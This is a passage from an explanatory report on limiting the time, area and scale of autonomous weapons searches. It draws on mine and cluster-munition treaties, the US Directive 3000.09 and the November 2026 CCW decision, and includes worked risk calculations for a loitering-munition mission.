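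This is the best objection to measuring control by time and area alone, and every proposal discussed here takes at least some account of it. But "empty" combines two properties that users should assess separately: how many civilians and look-alikes are in the area now, and how quickly that number and the other relevant facts change, which is called dynamism.

The number of civilians in an area determines how much harm a mistake might do, but how soon a correct judgment goes out of date depends on the area's dynamism, or how quickly it changes. A fishing village at two in the morning is full of people, but very little changes before dawn. Staff who know where the houses are could exclude them from the search area with a wide margin, and the map would probably still be accurate three hours later. An evacuated town can be highly dynamic because its residents may start to return as soon as the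 shelling stops, so a map that shows nobody there could be dangerously wrong after the same three hours.

The rate *c* in the formula is a simple measure of dynamism. If the user's beliefs were all correct at activation, then

chance that at least one has become wrong = 1 − exp(−*cAt*)

In a four-hour search of 100 square kilometres of desert, with one relevant change per 10,000 square kilometres each hour, the chance that a belief has become wrong by the end is about 4%. In a six-minute search of two square kilometres of a town, with one relevant change per two square kilometres each hour, the chance is nearly 10%, although the area multiplied by the time is 2,000 times smaller. These rates are invented for illustration, and none of the works discussed here measures real ones.

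Without such measurements, dynamism is the variable a user can most easily get wrong. The user can read the time from a clock and the area from a map exactly, but has to estimate the rate of change from past experience, and that estimate can go out of date. A desert track that one lorry a day has used for years may carry a thousand refugees on the day a border opens. The longer a weapon searches, the longer its user relies on the old estimate of dynamism, which is another reason to keep some limit on time even in places that seem safe.

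### What an update can and can't renew

People can reduce the effects of dynamism by rechecking the facts during the search. How much this helps depends on who checks and what they can find out. The table gives a rough guide for a strike on a vehicle.

| Fact | The weapon's own sensors | An operator watching its video | New intelligence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vehicle is | Can renew it | Can renew it | Often arrives too late |
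| Who is standing nearby | Can renew it only if designed and tested for this | Can renew it if the picture is clear and the operator is paying attention | Rarely precise enough |
| Who is inside the vehicle or the house beside it | Rarely | Sometimes, for example if people get in or out on camera | Sometimes, from aid organisations or informants |
| Whether destroying the vehicle still brings a military advantage | Can't renew it | Only with news from headquarters | Can renew it |
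| Whether the original report was true | At most, a reading may contradict it | At most, the video may contradict it | Can renew it if the source is independent |

No single source covers every row, so an update renews only the facts that somebody has checked. Cook suggests that the submarine-hunting vessel could check in with an operator regularly. If an assumption behind its mission, such as the absence of fishing boats from a patrol area, fails once every 30 days on average, the chance that it still holds at the end of a 90-day patrol is 5%. If somebody looks for fishing boats every day and finds none, the chance that the assumption still holds a day later is 97%. A check-in where the operator only confirms that the vessel is working and tells it to continue does not update the assumption.

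A message can also change what the weapon may do. Schmitt and Thurnher envisage operators altering a weapon's settings during a search, for example after reports of displaced civilians in the area. Such an update is valuable because the sensors might never have detected those people. The legal effect of an update is less clear. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that new instructions may start a new attack, while resuming a suspended attack might not. A new attack would presumably need new legal assessments. If every new instruction also restarted a time limit, an operator could keep a weapon searching for days by making trivial changes. Restarting the limit only after the relevant facts have been checked again would prevent this.

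Some weapons can't receive updates. Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders to recognise that the launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgment if they expect jamming or plan to use a weapon underwater.

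## What limits on time and area exist, and how could one be calculated?

A sea mine can't receive new instructions once it is in the water, and in 1907 governments agreed on a time limit for one type. Hague Convention VIII, whose text the US State Department has published, covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids armed forces to lay unanchored ones unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The purpose, according to the preamble, is to keep peaceful shipping as safe as possible in wartime.

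The one-hour rule also limits area, because an unanchored mine drifts. In a 2-knot current, a mine can drift 3.7 km in an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 43 square kilometres. In a day it can drift 89 km, and the circle grows to about 25,000 square kilometres. The hour runs from the loss of control, as in Cook's test, not from the last time anyone looked for ships.

The convention sets no limit in hours for an anchored mine, which stays where the crew put it. Governments promise only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time" and, if nobody is watching the mines any longer, to warn shipowners about the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. But a mine that breaks loose must become harmless at once, and so must a torpedo that has missed. The drafters thus let a weapon stay armed much longer when its location was known than when it could be anywhere.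 The same reasoning suggests that a loitering munition should disarm as soon as it leaves its search area, even if it has hours left on its time limit.

The convention has had little direct legal force because it applies only if every country in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, including both world wars. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which can react to a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

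### Landmines

Landmines can kill people long after the soldiers who laid them have left, so the CCW's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets time limits for some of them. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the protocol aims to limit the indiscriminate damage that landmines cause.

The strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, as many as 100 could still be live after 30 days but no more than one after 120 days, so the backup would have to disable 99 of those 100.

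For other anti-personnel mines, the time limit depends on how well the army keeps civilians away.

| How the army uses the mines | Time limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scatters them from a distance | 30 and 120 days, with the failure rates above | It records the estimated area and warns civilians if circumstances permit |
| Lays them without a fenced and guarded perimeter | The same | It records the location |
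| Lays them inside a marked, monitored and fenced area | None | It keeps civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving or hands the area to forces that accept responsibility for it |
| Places mines that fire fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, without a fence | 72 hours | The unit stays very close by and watches the area to keep civilians out |

An army can therefore replace a time limit with a fence and guards, which supports the earlier point that an estimate of civilian presence stays valid for as long as the fence keeps civilians out. The 72-hour rule requires soldiers to watch the area throughout. Without that condition, three days would be far too long on a path that people use every morning.

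*Amended Protocol II* sets no maximum size for a minefield, but it forbids an army to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, so two barracks don't justify mining everything between them. It also requires users taking precautions to consider, among other things, the effect on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield". They therefore have to think about the whole period in which the mines may explode, much as the ICRC says users of autonomous weapons must.

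Mines against vehicles are closer to the weapons in most of the earlier examples, and the rules for them are weaker. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance must, "to the extent feasible", stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. The protocol sets no number of days, so an army could say that a mine across a likely invasion route serves its purpose for years. Governments discussed stricter rules under the CCW in 2006, but a paper from those talks, now in UNODA's library, lists "active life" (how long a mine may stay dangerous) among the most controversial issues.

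### Submunitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions over a target. Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a note for the UN's legal library, describes the two main objections to these weapons. The weapons easily hit both soldiers and civilians across a wide area, and many submunitions fail to explode at first but kill people later. During Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, up to 4 million submunitions landed on Lebanon, where the unexploded ones made farmland unusable and endangered people in schools and markets.

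A weapon with submunitions escapes the ban on these grounds only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each weighs more than 4 kg
- each is designed to detect and attack a single target object
- each can destroy itself electronically
- each has an electronic feature that makes it deactivate itself

The first and third conditions limit how many things one weapon can hit, which keeps it from saturating a wide area. The minimum weight presumably excludes the small bomblets that armies scatter by the hundred. The last two conditions deal with duds. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon described earlier fails the first condition because it scatters 40 munitions, although each targets its own vehicle.

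None of the conditions sets a limit in hours or square kilometres. They restrict what ICRC papers call "scale", while the general law on attacks governs the choice of place. A weapon with nine submunitions could meet all five conditions and still be unlawful to use over a car park full of civilian lorries.

States that wanted to keep cluster munitions had proposed a performance standard instead, such as a failure rate below 1%. Riordan reports that supporters of a ban objected that tests take place in perfect conditions, while in combat soldiers fire in haste and submunitions get caught in trees or land on soft ground. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but can't establish from a test range how many will fail in combat. A limit on hours is similarly easier to verify than a limit on the probability of a wrong strike.

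### The American directive

The US rule for autonomous weapons covers both time and area but sets no numerical limit on either. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

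Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the clause, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version mentioned only time. He concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The 2023 text is softer in one respect, though, because the 2012 version said that testing must "ensure" these results.

A commander who intends a nine-hour search of 1,000 square kilometres can satisfy this clause if the weapon stays within that time and area. The clause covers whether the weapon does what the commander wants, but not whether the commander knows enough about the area. The law of war governs that second question, and the directive separately requires users to obey it. The provision on operator input has a similar gap, because an operator can press "continue" without checking any facts.

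Other parts of the directive restrict the kind of place where a weapon may operate. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An approved weapon may need a new review if modifications substantially change its intended surroundings or targets. The Department of Defense must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and it doesn't apply to mines.

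A newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording on time and area, because the directive was due to be updated by 3 September 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that an earlier Pentagon order, on the use of commercial AI models, had implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should change, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

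A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to defend the existing safeguards, including the requirement that weapons be "geographically delimited in use". He warns that a rushed revision could lead to civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. He adds that an enemy could trick hastily fielded weapons into such an attack so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. This gives commanders a selfish reason to accept boundaries, since an enemy has fewer chances to trick a weapon into hitting something valuable if the weapon is confined to a small area.

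CSIS wants the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that assigns targets to many drones at once. That would close one gap but make the time limit harder to apply. A munition stops searching when its fuel runs out, whereas command software may run for months. If the limit ran from the day the software was switched on, it could rule out strikes based on new information, and if it ran from each order, it could allow strikes based on old information. Limiting the age of the information behind each strike would avoid both problems.

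### The November 2026 decision

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the time, area and scale over which autonomous weapons operate. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, could have started negotiations on one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the five-day meeting.

At first, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a deadline of one year. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Delegates had also qualified the protocol's purpose, so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

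A text that only clarifies existing law could require users to be able to foresee a weapon's effects, and leave each army to decide how many hours that allows. A fixed maximum time or area, or a rule that no civilians may be present, would probably count as new law, because the existing rules contain neither.

In the early hours of Saturday, the majority offered a weaker text, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left open whether the instrument will be binding, and that phrase does not require it to include a limit on time or area. Because the decision requires consensus, any one state can block a limit it opposes.

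The resistance is better documented than the reasons for it. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both wanted a process that committed them to nothing, and that they had already weakened an expert group's report in September. Military demand probably plays a part too. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and says most uncrewed systems become useless if jamming or distance cuts the link to their operator. A government that sees autonomy as the solution has a reason to avoid limits that would end a weapon's search soon after the link fails.

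Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Riordan describes how Norway and other countries did this for cluster munitions, after five years of CCW talks stalled on the same consensus rule. Their separate process produced a treaty 15 months after its first conference. The treaty included the five conditions on submunitions, but several militarily important states never joined. *Amended Protocol II*, on the other hand, shows that the CCW itself can agree on numbers of days. A treaty without the main producers could probably set tighter limits on autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to use them.

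### A limit for one mission

None of these rules gives commanders a method for calculating a limit for a particular attack. One way is to use the formulas from the earlier sections.

Suppose a drone crew is watching a convoy of requisitioned lorries full of soldiers when cloud hides it. The commander wants to send a loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres an hour, and will accept a 5% chance that the attack goes wrong. The soldiers could get out and the lorries return to civilian use, which happens at a rate *h* of 0.2 per hour. The munition could also attack a look-alike, which happens at a rate *b* of 0.005 per square kilometre.

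If a change of status were the only danger, the search could last until the chance of no change had fallen to 95%:

time = −ln(0.95) / 0.2 = 0.26 hours, or about 15 minutes

If false attacks were the only danger, the same calculation would give an area:

area = −ln(0.95) / 0.005 = about 10 square kilometres

The munition covers 10 square kilometres in about six minutes, so a commander who ordered both limits would in practice be applying the second. By then the total risk would be about 7%, because some of the lorries' risk of changing status has built up as well. To keep the total at 5%, the two dangers have to share it. With *Q* for the area searched per hour and *p* for the tolerance,

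time = −ln(1 − *p*) / (*h* + *bQ*) = 0.0513 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.073 hours

That is a little over four minutes, during which the munition covers 7.3 square kilometres. False attacks account for five sevenths of the risk, and the change of status accounts for the rest.

The result assumes that somebody saw the convoy at the moment of activation. If the last look was *a* hours earlier, part of the tolerance has gone before the munition begins:

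time = (−ln(1 − *p*) − *ha*) / (*h* + *bQ*)

After a five-minute delay, three minutes of search time remain. After ten minutes, a minute and a half remains. After about 15 minutes, none remains, and the commander has to find the convoy again before launching. The three-hour-old reconnaissance flight from the earlier example would leave no search time.

A search this short is useful only if the convoy is already nearly in sight. At 30 km/h, the convoy can leave a circle of 7.3 square kilometres within about three minutes. If it could be anywhere in a district of 50 square kilometres, the munition would have a 15% chance of finding it in the time allowed. A commander who needs better odds has to change one of the inputs, and the table shows the effect of each change.

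| Change to the example | Time allowed | Area searched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 minutes | 7.3 km² |
| Tolerance of 1% instead of 5% | 52 seconds | 1.4 km² |
| Twice as many look-alikes | 2.6 minutes | 4.3 km² |
| Sensor misreads a tenth as many look-alikes | 12 minutes | 21 km² |
| Status changes a tenth as often | 5.9 minutes | 9.9 km² |
| Ten munitions search separate ground at once | 36 seconds | 9.9 km² in total |
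| The target is a warship on the open sea | 47 hours | 4,700 km² |

The better sensor reduces risk far more than the more stable target does, because most of the risk in this example comes from look-alikes. The row with ten munitions shows that a limit on time alone isn't enough, since each munition could stay within a four-minute limit while the group posed about six times the permitted risk. The calculation for the warship assumes that there is one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, that the weapon misidentifies 1% of merchant ships, and that the warship's status changes once every 10,000 hours. The resulting limit is longer than most loitering munitions can fly. A treaty that set the same time limit for every weapon would be either too loose to control the risk on land or stricter than necessary at sea.

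### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that both rates are constant and independent, and that look-alikes are scattered at random. Earlier examples showed how a timetable or a weapon's own first strike can break those assumptions. The formula is also too strict in one respect, because it counts every change of status as a failure, even if the munition never finds the convoy.

Leaving out people nearby is more serious. On the quiet track described earlier, someone is in the danger zone 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the whole tolerance. If the commander counts any passer-by in the zone as a failure, a person, or a sensor that reliably detects people, would have to check the zone just before impact.

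No law sets a tolerance of 5% or any other figure, and the ICRC doesn't suggest one. The Department of Defense directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but that passage gives no figure. The percentages in *Amended Protocol II* are for how often a mechanism may fail and don't cover errors in a person's judgment about a target.

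Whoever sets a tolerance also has to specify which missions and what kinds of harm it covers. If an army runs 100 missions, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, it should expect about five to go wrong, and at least one almost certainly will. Keeping the combined risk for all 100 at 5% would leave each munition less than three seconds to search. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between hitting an empty van and hitting a bus, although most people would accept only a much lower chance of hitting the bus.

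The munition's speed and the width of the strip its sensor covers are easy to get from the manufacturer. The rate at which it misreads look-alikes comes from tests, but a sensor may do worse in smoke and rain than on a test range. Critics raised the same objection about cluster munitions. Estimating the density of look-alikes requires a recent survey of the whole search area, and staff who had the drones to do one might not need a munition that searches by itself.

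The commander is least likely to know how often the target's status changes. At a rate of 0.2 per hour, staff would have to watch lorries in military use for about 100 lorry-hours to see 20 changes, and their estimate of the rate would still have a margin of error of more than 40% either way. If they saw no change in ten lorry-hours, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per hour, at 95% confidence.

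Rough inputs can be enough to reject a plan. Suppose the commander knows only that the status changes between 0.1 and 0.3 times an hour, and that there are between 0.0025 and 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre. The permitted search then lasts between about two and nine minutes. These limits shouldn't be treated as exact, but if the munition kept meeting new vehicles for the full four hours its fuel allows, the chance of a failure would be about 75% even with the most favourable of these values.
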